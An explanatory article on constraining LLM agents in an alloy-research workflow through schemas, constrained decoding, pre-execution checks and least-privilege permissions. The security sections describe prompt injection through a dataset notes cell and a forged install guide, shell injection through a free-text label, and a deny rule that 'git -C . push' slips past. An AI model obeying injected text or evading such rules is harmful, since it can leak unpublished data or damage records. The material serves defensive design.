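# Limiting an LLM agent in a scientific workflow with output templates and task-scoped permissions

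## What an agent can do in a scientific workflow, and where limits apply

An LLM agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that reads and generates text. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. Research groups use such agents to run simulations, query predictive models and pick the next samples to measure. Most actions open to an agent are irrelevant to its task, and a few can do damage. To narrow the range, its builders can confine its outputs to templates, which are fixed forms in which the model fills only certain slots. They can also restrict its permission scope, which is the set of tools, arguments, data and credentials available to it for one task.

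### The agent loop and the alloy example

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) divides an agent into a model, tools and a context. A tool is a software function, such as a database query or a routine that fits a model to data. The context is text that contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and every earlier action with its result. At each step, the software sends the whole context to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request to run a function with given arguments. After a tool call, the software runs the function, adds the result to the context and runs the model again.

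The model never runs anything itself. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the developer writes a schema for each tool, and the model receives only that schema and the tool's results, not the code behind them. A schema is a machine-checkable statement of the fields, types and values that a request may contain. Software that the developer controls always handles the model's request before it is executed, and most of the limits discussed below apply at that step.

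A workflow is a set of computational or laboratory steps with declared inputs, outputs and order. The running example here is an alloy research workflow from *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026). The first step loads a dataset of known alloys, the second trains a predictive model on columns of that dataset, and the third uses the model to search for new compositions with the properties the user wants. In the paper's sample tool call, the agent requests the "alloy_inverse_design" workflow, supplies a dataset identifier, two target properties (yield strength and creep life), a maximum for chromium and a minimum for cobalt, and asks for 50 candidates.

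Existing systems differ a good deal in how much they leave to the agent. Peivaste and Belouettar (2026), in *From Phase Prediction to Phase Design*, built an agent that proposes high-entropy alloys, which contain four or more principal elements. They trained the phase predictor themselves on 4,753 experimental records, so the agent performs only the last of the three steps. It has three tools. One tests whether a composition is physically valid, one returns the predicted probability of each crystal phase, and one gets a suggestion from a conventional optimiser. The agent in *OptiMat Alloys* (2026) has seven tool functions, which cover the work from generating an atomic structure to predicting its properties. The least restricted agents have a code tool, which runs whatever program the model writes.

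### What the limits are for

The most common fault is inventing parameters. Models call functions that do not exist and supply arguments that nobody gave them. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) adds a validation step to tool calling for this reason. In the alloy workflow, the user may not have specified how to test the predictive model. The agent then picks a method and finishes the run, and the user can easily miss that choice in the output.

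Choices of that sort also make runs hard to repeat. Strickland and colleagues point out that identical prompts can lead a model to write different algorithms or set different parameter defaults. They interviewed 18 experts from ten industrial organisations, who wanted free conversation while exploring but stable, repeatable computation for anything that enters the scientific record. (The interviewees came from the professional network of Intellegens, the company where most of the paper's authors work, so they may lean towards firms that already use machine learning.)

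The usual remedy is provenance, the record of which data, tool versions and parameters produced a result. Strickland and colleagues propose software that saves a snapshot of the workflow definition for each run, along with the final parameters, timestamps, computing environment details and any failures. This record lets a colleague find out later why two runs disagree, though it does not prevent a bad run. To explain the disagreement, it must also cover the randomness inside the tools, such as the seed of a training algorithm.

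An agent's mistakes matter more when its choices determine what goes into a furnace or a diffractometer. In *LLM-guided phase diagram construction through high-throughput experimentation* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose which alloys to measure, eight per cycle from a list of 231 compositions. The researchers ran each selection ten times and took the majority vote, which gives some protection against a single unusual run, but if most of the runs had shared a misreading, the resulting choices would still have gone to the instruments. In computational work, the agent's loop runs until the model decides to stop, so a confused agent can keep training models until an outside limit interrupts it.

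Prompt injection is a different kind of problem because it usually involves an attacker. The term refers to text in data that the agent reads and follows as if it were an instruction. Suppose the downloaded alloy dataset has a free-text notes column, and one cell asks the reader to post the laboratory's unpublished compositions to a web address. A person would find this odd, but the model receives the cell in the same context as the user's request. Kim and colleagues attribute the whole problem to this lack of separation between instructions and data. They also describe a less obvious version in which the hostile text gives the agent no orders. The user asks the agent to find and follow a program's installation guide, and the agent finds a forged one and runs the attacker's commands while doing what the user asked.

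An agent can also depart from its task when no attacker is involved. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a mild case, in which an agent asked to summarise one entry in an issue tracker notices that the entry depends on another and summarises both. Users often want this. If the alloy agent found its predictor weak, it might look for more data, which could be helpful, or relabel the records that the predictor gets wrong, which would ruin the study. Christodorescu and colleagues judge whether such a change is acceptable by where the text that prompted it came from and how far the change goes. A schema that checks only the form of a call can't take either into account.

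### Form and authority

A template restricts the form and values of an action, while a permission scope restricts which actions and resources the agent can reach. Two cases from the alloy workflow show why neither can replace the other, although builders sometimes treat one as a substitute.

Suppose a laboratory keeps two datasets, a compilation from the literature and its own raw measurements. The agent removes duplicates from the compilation, but when it saves the cleaned table, it uses the identifier of the raw measurements. The schema accepts the call because that identifier exists and every column has the declared type, so the cleaned compilation overwrites the raw measurements. Read-only access to the raw data would have prevented this, but better formatting by the agent would not have.

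An agent that may only read the compilation and run code in an isolated directory can still produce misleading test scores. Alloy data tend to be imbalanced. Peivaste and Belouettar had 1,915 records of one phase (body-centred cubic) and only 145 of another (the same structure mixed with intermetallic compounds). A common remedy is to generate synthetic records of the rare class from the existing ones. If the agent does this before it sets the test records aside, some of the synthetic training records will be derived from test records, and the predictor's test score will be inflated. Peivaste and Belouettar resampled only the training portion to avoid this leak. An agent that got the order wrong would not violate its permissions. A template that fixed the order of the steps would prevent the error, but a template for the code tool would not, because its one slot holds an entire program.

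Output templates and task-scoped permissions can overlap in the arguments of a call. If a schema for saving data accepts only the dataset that the current task concerns, rather than any dataset in the laboratory, it also acts as a permission. It still helps to treat the two limits separately, because the rules for a well-formed call can be set once for each tool, while the right amount of access changes from one task to the next.

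The standard way to limit a program's access is least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the access its current job requires. It goes back to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed it among eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Their main argument was that it limits the damage from an accident or error, so it applies even when there is no attacker. It also reduces the number of programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Conventional software has a fixed purpose, so its developer can work out the necessary permissions in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent's job is known only once the user has stated it. An agent told to comment on one issue needs permission to open that issue and write in its comment box, and a later request to summarise the issue requires different permissions.

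### Four places to put a limit

Developers can implement a rule such as "Leave the raw measurements alone" in the prompt, in the decoder, in a check before execution, or in the credentials and operating system. The choice affects what happens when the model ignores or misreads the rule.

If a rule is only written in the prompt, nothing blocks a call that breaks it. Training the rule into the model makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Christodorescu and colleagues note that such a rule holds only with some probability, which depends on the input and the surrounding context. They imagine a model that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, and warn that attackers can exploit the other 1%. Long runs are risky even without an attacker. If each of 100 calls had an independent 1% chance of breaking the rule, the chance of at least one breach would be about 63%. Prompts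 are still the right place for advice that the agent should set aside when evidence contradicts it. Peivaste and Belouettar put rules of thumb about electron counts and mixing enthalpy in the system prompt, and the agent treats the predictor's output as overriding them.

The decoder is the software that turns the model's probabilities into text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the required form. This prevents invented field names, but a model that misunderstands the request can still fill the form with wrong or invented values. OpenAI offers constrained decoding to developers, and its *Structured Outputs* lists two exceptions to the guarantee: the model may refuse the request on safety grounds, or the answer may hit its length limit before it is complete. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared function calls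 with and without a schema imposed during decoding. For the Llama and Mistral models, whose calls were already valid in form every time, the schema changed accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. In examples from *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), the constraint fixed calls with misspelt or wrongly capitalised argument names, but other calls still failed because the model had chosen a permitted value that was wrong.

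A check before execution determines whether a finished call may run. The check in *Try, Check and Retry* confirms that the function exists, the argument names match, no required argument is missing, and each value has the declared type. If the model ignores an instruction that the check covers, the call does not run, and the software can return the error to the model for another attempt. This works only if the model cannot skip the check. Peivaste and Belouettar provide their test of physical validity as one of the agent's tools, so it runs only when the model calls it, unless other software also runs it. Strickland and colleagues reserve the term "schema-gated" for systems in which every action must be validated before execution. Even in those systems, a gate that checks one call at a time will pass a predictor trained on the wrong property for the search that follows. Catching that error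 requires validating the whole plan.

Checks before execution can also enforce permissions. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, states that the surrounding program enforces the permission rules and that instructions in the prompt cannot change them. Anthropic also notes that a rule refusing commands that begin with "git push", which sends files to a remote repository, does not match "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this kind of failure when they advised designers to list what a program may do and refuse everything else. Mistakes in a list of permitted actions are easier to notice because they block legitimate work and someone soon complains, while a harmful command missing from a list of forbidden actions may run unnoticed.

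The final limits come from credentials and the operating system, which act on what a program actually attempts. If the agent's database account has read-only rights to the raw measurements, the database rejects a call to overwrite them, regardless of the model's intent or what earlier checks missed. In a sandbox, the operating system similarly blocks access to files and network connections outside a set boundary. Anthropic recommends using a sandbox alongside permission rules because the sandbox's restrictions still apply after a prompt injection has misled the model.

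However, the University of Vermont warns staff and students in *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* that the built-in sandbox governs shell commands and the processes they start, but not the agent's own file-reading tool, which needs separate permission rules. It says the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything the agent reads. An operating system also controls access to files, accounts and network addresses, but doesn't track which data belong to a test set, so even a perfectly configured sandbox would not stop the agent that resampled its alloy data too early.

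## Making each output fit a template

The call that launches the alloy workflow is a convenient first template. The version below omits the sample call's two composition limits to keep the arithmetic short, and adds a slot for the method used to test the predictive model.

### Choosing the slots

The developer first decides which choices depend on the user's request. The learning algorithm, the random seed, the output folder and the order of resampling and splitting should be the same in every run, so they stay in ordinary code, where the model cannot change them. The template then has four slots for the choices that do depend on the request.

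| Slot | Type | Permitted values | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Allowed list | Literature compilation, laboratory tensile tests, laboratory creep tests | 3 |
| Target properties | Allowed list | Any one or two of yield strength, creep life, hardness and density | 10 |
| Validation method | Allowed list | Random groups, groups split by alloy family | 2 |
| Candidates | Integer | 1 to 100 | 100 |

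Both validation methods divide the records into groups, train the predictor on all but one group and test it on the group left out. Random grouping can put near-copies of the same alloy in both the training and test sets, making the predictor look more accurate than it is. Splitting by alloy family tests it on unfamiliar alloys. The template can't determine which method suits the study, but it requires the agent to state its choice where the user can see it.

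The four properties give ten choices (four single properties and six pairs). A developer could instead define this slot as an array of one or two property names. Without a rule against repeats, the schema would then allow 20 arrays, because it would accept the same property twice and treat the two orders of a pair as different. Listing the ten choices as named values avoids both problems.

The model returns only the slot values, usually in JSON, a text format of named fields:

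`{"dataset": "lit_compilation", "targets": "yield_strength+creep_life", "validation": "by_family", "candidates": 50}`

Ordinary code then checks the four values, looks up the file path for "lit_compilation", adds the fixed settings and writes the configuration file with a standard JSON library. The model never writes a path or a command. The same four values always produce the same file, so a colleague can rebuild it from a record of those values.

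*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of restriction, and this template uses both. A format constraint fixes the structure, such as the braces and field names. A validity constraint excludes values that can't be right, such as a word where the task needs an integer. Most of a template's value for a scientific workflow comes from its validity constraints, because a developer can repair a missing brace automatically but can't guess which dataset the agent meant.

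### Free text in scripts and shells

Suppose the team adds a fifth slot, a free-text label that helps users find their runs. The code puts the label between quotation marks in the training command, then passes the command to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. If the label contains a closing quotation mark, a semicolon and another command, the shell treats the quotation mark as the end of the label and the semicolon as the end of the training command, then runs the other command.

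The call passes because the schema required only that the label be a string, and constrained decoding would have allowed it too. This one careless slot lets the model run any command the account is permitted to run. An attacker could exploit this by asking for a particular run label in the notes column of a downloaded dataset. Even without an attacker, a stray quotation mark in a label can break the command.

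Scientific code has a version of this fault that is easier to overlook. Suppose a user wants to train only on alloys tested above 600 °C, so the developer adds a text slot for the condition and evaluates the text as a Python expression. The slot accepts any Python expression, including one that deletes files. The developer can instead use three closed slots and have code build the query from them: a column from a list, a comparison sign from a list and a number within a range.

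Where a workflow needs free text, it is safer to start the program directly, without a shell, and pass each value as a separate argument, so that a semicolon has no special meaning. Two smaller risks remain. The program may read a label that begins with a hyphen as one of its own options, and a label used in a file name can contain "../", which leads out of the intended folder. Requiring each label to be a letter followed by at most 39 letters, digits or underscores prevents both problems. The user's own wording can go in a database field that no program executes, although an agent that reads the field later could still treat the text as an instruction.

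### Counting the possible calls

Without the label, the number of different calls is the product of the choices in the four slots:

3 × 10 × 2 × 100 = 6,000

The team can test every option in a space this small, which no one could do for a code tool. If a dry run that builds the configuration file and checks the column names takes one second, the full set takes 100 minutes.

The dry run may well find calls that fit the template but make no sense. For example, if the tensile dataset has no creep-life column, it has only three properties, which gives six ways to choose one or two. The number of meaningful calls then falls to (10 + 10 + 6) × 2 × 100 = 5,200. The other 800 specify a predictor of creep life, which the dataset does not record. To exclude them, the developer can write a separate branch of the schema for each dataset or check in code that the dataset contains the chosen properties.

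The number of calls a template permits is a poor measure of its risk. Restoring the two composition limits as whole percentages from 0 to 100 multiplies the count by 101 twice, to about 61 million, but every added call is still a search for alloys. The safe label pattern above permits more than 10^71 labels, and a wrong one makes somebody spend a minute searching. A template with a single yes-or-no slot that decides whether to delete the raw measurements permits only two calls, but the call that deletes them is worse than any of the 61 million searches.

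Counting also gives every call the same weight, although a model makes some calls often and others almost never. It leaves out the code behind the template, too. If that code resamples the data before setting aside the test records, all 6,000 calls return inflated scores. The count also doesn't capture errors that arise between steps when each call is acceptable by itself.

### Instructions, retries and constrained decoding

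The simplest way to make an output fit a template is to describe the template in the prompt. In *Inference-Time Feedback for Reasoning Controllability in Diffusion Language Models*, Barbour and Zhan (2026) measured how well small models follow such instructions. They wrote 50 prompts about scientific tasks, such as planning a toxicity study or measuring thermal conductivity, and asked for five fixed headings, two to four bullet points under most of them, and a closing marker. Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, included all the headings in 56% of its answers and met the bullet rule in 50%. For a version with 0.6 billion parameters, the rates were 32% and 8%. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, so truncation may explain some of the failures. Larger current models probably do better.

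Asking a model to correct its own output does not replace checking that output against the template. When Barbour and Zhan had each model criticise and rewrite its own draft, the share of Qwen3-8B answers with all the required headings fell from 56% to 28%. Every revised answer ended with the closing marker, but the researchers' software added the marker wherever it was missing, so that gain is weak evidence that the models improved.

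In validate-and-retry, ordinary code checks the model's output against the schema and asks for another if the output is invalid. The error message can name the exact fault, such as that "candidates" was 500 and the maximum is 100. Because the check is a program, it can also enforce rules that a schema states poorly or not at all, such as that the chosen dataset must contain the chosen property. If 10% of attempts were invalid and attempts were independent, three in a row would fail about once in a thousand calls. Attempts are rarely independent, though, because a model that has misread the request tends to repeat its mistake. The developer therefore also needs to set a maximum number of attempts and plan for what happens when the agent reaches it.

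The number of retries needed depends on how often the model gets the form right unaided. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write test scripts for the SQLite database in a strict format. Only 2 of 500 attempts were valid, or about one in 250. The four-slot alloy call is far simpler, and most current models should complete it on the first or second try. A less obvious risk is that a retry changes the wrong thing. If an agent is told that the tensile dataset has no creep-life column, it may drop creep life from the request when it should have switched datasets. A record of the rejected attempts lets a reviewer see such substitutions.

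Constrained decoding prevents malformed output. Before generation starts, software compiles the schema into a set of rules, called a grammar. As the model writes, a parser tracks its position in the template and allows only tokens that could still lead to a valid output. Matching tokens to the grammar's symbols takes care, because a token may be a fragment of a property name or may join a quotation mark to the comma after it. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) identifies this matching as the hard part of making the method fast.

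The decoder then sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the remainder so that it sums to one. Write p(t | s) for the model's probability of token t after the text s. The masked probability q is

q(t | s) = p(t | s) / Z(s) if t is permitted after s, and 0 otherwise,

where Z(s) is the total probability that the model gave to all the permitted tokens.

Suppose the agent has reached the validation slot. The model gives 0.5 to a token that begins "random", 0.2 to one that begins "by_family", and the remaining 0.3 to methods that the template does not offer. Z, the total probability of the permitted tokens, is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Dividing by Z gives masked probabilities of 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.714 and 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.286. The two permitted tokens keep their ratio of five to two, and the forbidden methods get probability zero. A Z close to zero would mean that the model put almost all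 its probability on tokens the template forbids, perhaps because the slots cannot express the request.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reported that a new GPT-4o model matched complex schemas in 100% of the company's tests, against less than 40% for an older GPT-4 model. The comparison does not isolate the effect of constraining the output, because OpenAI had also trained the new model to understand schemas better. Willison, in *OpenAI structured outputs*, quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who described failures under constraint as rarer but "more catastrophic", since a confused model can get stuck in a loop that prints technically valid output. A template with only short, closed slots leaves much less room for such a loop than one with an unlimited text slot.

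These methods work well together. The prompt defines each slot, constrained decoding enforces the form, and a check in code covers rules that involve several slots. An agent that runs on a hosted model without constrained decoding can still use the other two.

### How masking can distort a choice

Masking blocks tokens that cannot lead to a valid output. It does not account for how likely the model was to reach a valid output from each remaining token, so it can change which valid output the model produces.

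Suppose an agent is filling in the property slot, and its first token can be "creep", with probability 0.6, or "yield", with probability 0.4. After "creep", the model would most likely write "creep_rate", which the template does not allow, and would write the permitted "creep_life" only 10% of the time. After "yield", it would write the permitted "yield_strength" 90% of the time.

| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Share under masking | Share among valid outputs |
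|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 60% | 14% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 40% | 86% |

The mask permits both first tokens, so the decoder picks A 60% of the time. The mask blocks "rate" and forces "life" only after the decoder picks A. If the model wrote freely and the software discarded every invalid output, A would make up 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36), or about 14%, of the remaining outputs. The decoder has turned a request for creep rate into a well-formed request for creep life, and nothing in the output shows the change. Always choosing the most likely token makes this worse, because the decoder then picks A every time.

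Nguyen and colleagues prove that, for a fixed prompt and fixed prior reasoning, masking never lowers the probability of the correct answer, provided that the template admits it. This is because the masked probability of a whole output equals its original probability divided by the product of the Z values along the way, none of which exceeds one. In the example, masking raises B from 0.36 to 0.4, so if B is correct, the agent does slightly better than with a single free attempt. Masking also raises A from 0.06 to 0.6. Discarding invalid outputs and trying again would have given B 86%, and would have taken about 2.4 attempts on average. The proof is compatible with the complaint about distortion because the proof compares masking with one free attempt, while the complaint compares masking with retrying until an output is valid.

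The same effect occurs in a real model. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, prompted Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1. Without constraints, it produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepted only 00000 and five-digit strings beginning with 1. Under masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because the decoder chose 0 as the first digit about half the time and then had to complete 00000.

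Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that masking at a given step is exact if and only if every permitted token is equally likely to lead to a valid ending. This suggests listing the permitted values in the prompt, so that the model puts little probability on anything else and the chance of a valid ending is close to one whichever token comes first. It also helps to avoid permitted names that begin like a plausible forbidden one, as "creep_life" does.

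### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park and colleagues gave the name grammar-aligned decoding to the task of producing only valid outputs while keeping the model's own relative preferences among them. In the example, an aligned decoder would choose A 14% of the time. It needs one more quantity at each step, the probability c(s, t) that the model, left to itself after writing t, would end with a valid output. The corrected probability of a token is proportional to

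p(t | s) × c(s, t).

For A and B this gives 0.06 and 0.36, as in the table. Ordinary masking amounts to setting c to 1 for every permitted token.

Computing c is hard because it requires adding up the model's probabilities for every possible valid ending, and the number of endings grows exponentially with length. For simpler statistical models, a program can share work between endings that pass through the same state. But a neural network's probability for the last token can depend on every token before it, so the sum does not break into reusable parts. Nie and colleagues also prove that for context-free grammars in general (the kind that describe nested structures such as program code), the exact calculation is #P-hard even when the model ignores context. Problems in that class involve counting solutions, and nobody knows an efficient method for them.

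Discarding invalid outputs and starting again samples exactly, but it can be impractically slow when the form is strict, as with the SQLite scripts. Researchers have therefore looked for approximations. The first, from Park and colleagues, samples repeatedly and records how much probability the mask removed after each prefix, which gradually corrects its estimate of c. According to Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues, this method can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge, and on the SQLite task its first 100 samples were further from the target than those from plain masking.

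Their alternative starts with a valid output made by masking, cuts it at a random point and generates a new ending, also by masking. It accepts or rejects the new version based on the probability the model assigns to each version, adjusted for how likely masking is to produce it. The intractable sum appears in both probabilities and cancels out. Every intermediate version is valid, so the user can stop at any time, and more steps bring the result closer to the target.

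*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model before the agent runs. For each grammar, the method samples 1,000 unconstrained outputs and records which are valid. From these, the small model learns to predict validity given the parser's state and the next token, and its predictions adjust the masked probabilities. Averaged over the paper's grammars for bit-vector expressions and database queries, the outputs were four to five times closer to the target distribution than under masking alone, by a standard measure of divergence. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking, while repeated sampling took up to 20 times as long. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model to fit the grammar, which improved its constrained outputs by an average of 9.8 points on three tasks without adding computation to each call.

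Small templates may allow an exact correction. Nie and colleagues tested tiny JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs and found that masking moved between 17% and 68% of the probability to the wrong outputs. For finite formats with up to 2,000 valid outputs, they computed c exactly and removed the error. The alloy template has three times that many valid outputs, so an exact correction looks feasible for a laboratory that runs its own model and can read its token probabilities. It is less clear whether the correction is worth the effort, because according to *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), this distortion causes only a minor part of the accuracy loss from required formats.

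### What current interfaces enforce

Developers usually write templates in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing JSON data. No interface discussed here supports all of it during decoding. *Providers comparison*, published by dottxt, a company that sells structured generation, states that every provider supports a different subset. The table lists support for the features that matter most for the alloy template, according to OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 documentation.

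| Schema feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed list | Yes, up to 1,000 values per schema | Yes, but capitalisation may differ |
| Numeric minimum and maximum | Yes | No |
| Text pattern | Yes | Simple patterns only |
| Array length | Minimum and maximum | Minimum of 0 or 1 only |
| Ban on repeated array items | Not listed | No |
| Optional fields | No, but a field may accept an empty value (null) | Yes, up to 24 per request |
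| Fields not named in the schema | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Recursive structures | Yes | No |

Developers are most likely to go wrong with the numeric range. If the alloy schema limits "candidates" to between 1 and 100, OpenAI's decoder enforces the limit, but Anthropic's interface rejects the raw schema with an error. Most of Anthropic's helper libraries avoid the error by moving the limit into the field's description, which guides the model but doesn't stop it from writing 500. Only some helper libraries check the finished answer against the original schema. Listing the integers from 1 to 100 as allowed values makes the decoder enforce the limit, and the whole template then needs only 115 listed values.

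Anthropic warns that the model may change the capitalisation of a listed value, typically in the letter after a space, and that the response then completes without an error. Lower-case identifiers joined by underscores, as in the alloy template, make this less likely, but the code that looks up the dataset should ignore case anyway. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* explains that developers must mark a tool's definition as strict to turn on constrained decoding for it.

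Support varies elsewhere too. OpenAI does not support patterns, numeric ranges or array lengths for fine-tuned models. Databricks does not support patterns, so code would have to check the safe label there. Amazon's cloud service rejects a schema with unsupported features before generation starts, according to AWS's *Structured output*. The dottxt interface can enforce the length of a text field and the number of items in an array.

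Laboratories that run open models choose a decoding library themselves. According to *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Outlines uses regular expressions and their corresponding finite automata, while XGrammar and Guidance use context-free grammars. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can handle four closed slots but not brackets nested to any depth. Özgü and colleagues note that the serving program SGLang can use XGrammar or Outlines, and that vLLM also includes XGrammar. All of these libraries are designed for models that write from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in several positions at once, so masking each position separately can produce invalid output. For example, if "1." and ".1" are both valid numbers, the model may take the first character from one and the second from the other, producing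 "..".

Field order also matters because the model fills the fields in sequence, and each choice can depend only on earlier ones. The dataset should come before the properties it contains. OpenAI keeps the order in the schema, while Anthropic moves optional fields to the end, so a developer who needs a specific order should make every field required.

Compiling a new schema delays the first request that uses it. Anthropic keeps the compiled version for 24 hours after its last use, but any change to the schema's structure requires recompiling. A template whose dataset list changes with every task will therefore cause this delay more often. Anthropic also tells customers to keep patient information out of schemas, because it protects the stored copies less strictly than prompts and answers. It makes sense to keep the names of unpublished alloys out too, and to use neutral dataset identifiers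 instead.

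## Templates and the accuracy of the answer

A required format can change an answer's content as well as its layout. Researchers use the term "format tax" for the accuracy a model loses when it must answer in a set format instead of free text. Published estimates range from below zero to more than 40 percentage points. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers wrote the prompts and scored the answers.

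### The original claim and the objection to it

In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues tested five models on tasks such as school mathematics and joining the last letters of four names. When they prompted Meta's Llama-3-8B to answer in JSON with a given schema, its mathematics score fell from 75% to 49% and its last-letter score from 70% to 28%.

One of the largest losses came from the order of the fields. GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode guarantees valid JSON but not a particular schema. On the last-letter task, every response in that mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model gave its answer before doing any of the reasoning. It scored under 2%, compared with 57% in free text.

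Formats improved accuracy when the task was to choose from a list. On a medical task with 49 possible diagnoses, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 42% in free text and 85% in JSON mode. The alloy template is closer to this task than to a mathematics problem, because three of its four slots are short lists. A strict format is more likely to reduce accuracy when an agent must decide which alloys to measure next, because that decision takes more reasoning.

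In *Say What You Mean*, a post for the vendor dottxt, Kurt objected that the comparison was unequal. The free-text prompt described the expected answer, while a JSON-mode prompt in the study's records told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt then wrote one prompt that described the JSON form and included a worked example. With that prompt, Llama-3-8B scored 73% on the last-letter task without enforcement and 77% when the decoder enforced the form. On 150 questions, the difference is about six answers, which is too few to show that enforcement helps. Both scores are far above the 8% the original study reported for this model in JSON mode.

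### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Kurt's test covered one model and three tasks. Lee and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of free-text answers, answers to a prompt that asked for a format, and answers to the same prompt with masking switched on. They designed it to separate the accuracy lost by asking for a format (the drop from the first set to the second) from the accuracy lost by masking (any further drop in the third).

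The study covered ten models and four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX). The tasks were 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions, 500 logic puzzles and 500 writing assignments. On the reasoning tasks, a correct answer counted even if it broke the required format, so the scores reflect reasoning more than correct formatting.

In the six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. The researchers tested 72 combinations of model, task and format and found a statistically significant effect in 39. In 36 of those, the effect was already present without masking. Most of the loss remained after they added the grammar or worked examples to the prompt.

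Answer length may partly explain the loss of accuracy. Formatted answers were shorter than the same model's free-text answers to the same questions 71% of the time. Correct answers became wrong most often, over 40% of the time, when the format changed the answer's length the most, in either direction. This is consistent with models writing down less of their working when asked for formatted output, although the correlation alone can't prove it.

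Formats also affected writing. Asking five models to write directly in LaTeX lowered the quality scores of their prose by 5 to 16 points, and removing the markup before judging barely changed the drop. An agent that reports on an alloy study should therefore draft the text first and then typeset it.

Without masking, three newer hosted models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) scored 1 to 3 points higher on average with a requested format than in free text. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. Lee and colleagues caution that four models from three providers are too few to show that hosted models in general no longer lose accuracy when asked for a format.

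Masking to JSON did not harm GPT-5.4 nano's performance, but masking to XML cut its mathematics score from 89% to 30%. With XML, the model skipped the calculation and filled the answer field with placeholder text about solving the problem. GPT-5 nano scored 87% on the same XML prompt with masking, so the prompt did not cause the drop. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 nano on JSON and that the training did not carry over to other grammars. For the alloy template, JSON is the safer choice unless the team has tested another format on its own model.

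These averages are not a direct estimate of the accuracy the alloy call would lose. Lee and colleagues studied formats that only control how an answer is presented, and they warn against extending their results to function calls, where the constraint also rules out incorrect values.

### When masking cannot hurt

Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and expected format the same and changed only whether the decoder enforced that format. Across eleven open models and four reasoning tasks, constrained decoding matched or beat free decoding. This is because, as they prove, masking never lowers the probability of a correct answer that the format permits.

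Let x be the prompt, R the reasoning that the model has already written, Y* the correct answer of T tokens, and Z_t the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t. If the template permits Y*, then

P_masked(Y* | x, R) = P(Y* | x, R) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T).

No Z exceeds one, so the division cannot lower the probability of the correct answer. That probability rises if the mask removes a token that the model might have written in at least one step of the answer.

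Suppose the correct alloy call has three uncertain tokens and the model would write all three correctly with probability 0.36. If the Z values are 1, 0.8 and 0.9, their product is 0.72, and masking raises the probability to 0.36 / 0.72 = 0.5. If a decoder always picks the most likely token and would produce the correct answer without the mask, it produces the same answer with the mask, because the mask permits every token in that answer and each one is still the most likely at its step.

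The proof assumes that the constraint is sound, meaning that it allows the correct answer. Suppose a user wants alloys with low thermal conductivity, but thermal conductivity is not one of the template's four properties. Masking then gives the correct call probability zero, however likely it was without masking.

A milder mismatch occurs when the prompt and the template use different words. Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but allowed them to output only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. A developer can avoid this by listing each slot's allowed values in the prompt exactly as the template spells them.

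The reasoning R must also stay the same. If the mask covers the reasoning too, it may change how the model reasons, which can raise or lower accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", most scores rose slightly, but one model lost 6.6 points on competition mathematics.

Most of the gains came from ruling out impossible values. On the last-letter task, Llama-3-8B reasoned in free text and then gave its answer in JSON. Enforcing only the JSON form left its score at 54%, while also requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71%. In one case, the model's reasoning listed the letters o, y, a and a, but its answer was "oya". The four-letter rule turned this into "oyaa". The list of datasets and the range for the number of candidates in the alloy template also rule out impossible values.

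### Answers that software cannot read

Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it broke the requested format, even when a person could easily read it. A correct JSON object failed if the model wrapped it in code-block marks. Under this rule, Gemma-2-9B scored 0% on school mathematics in JSON without masking and 87% with it. Only 0.2% of the unmasked answers passed the parser, so the higher score mostly reflects valid formatting rather than better mathematics.

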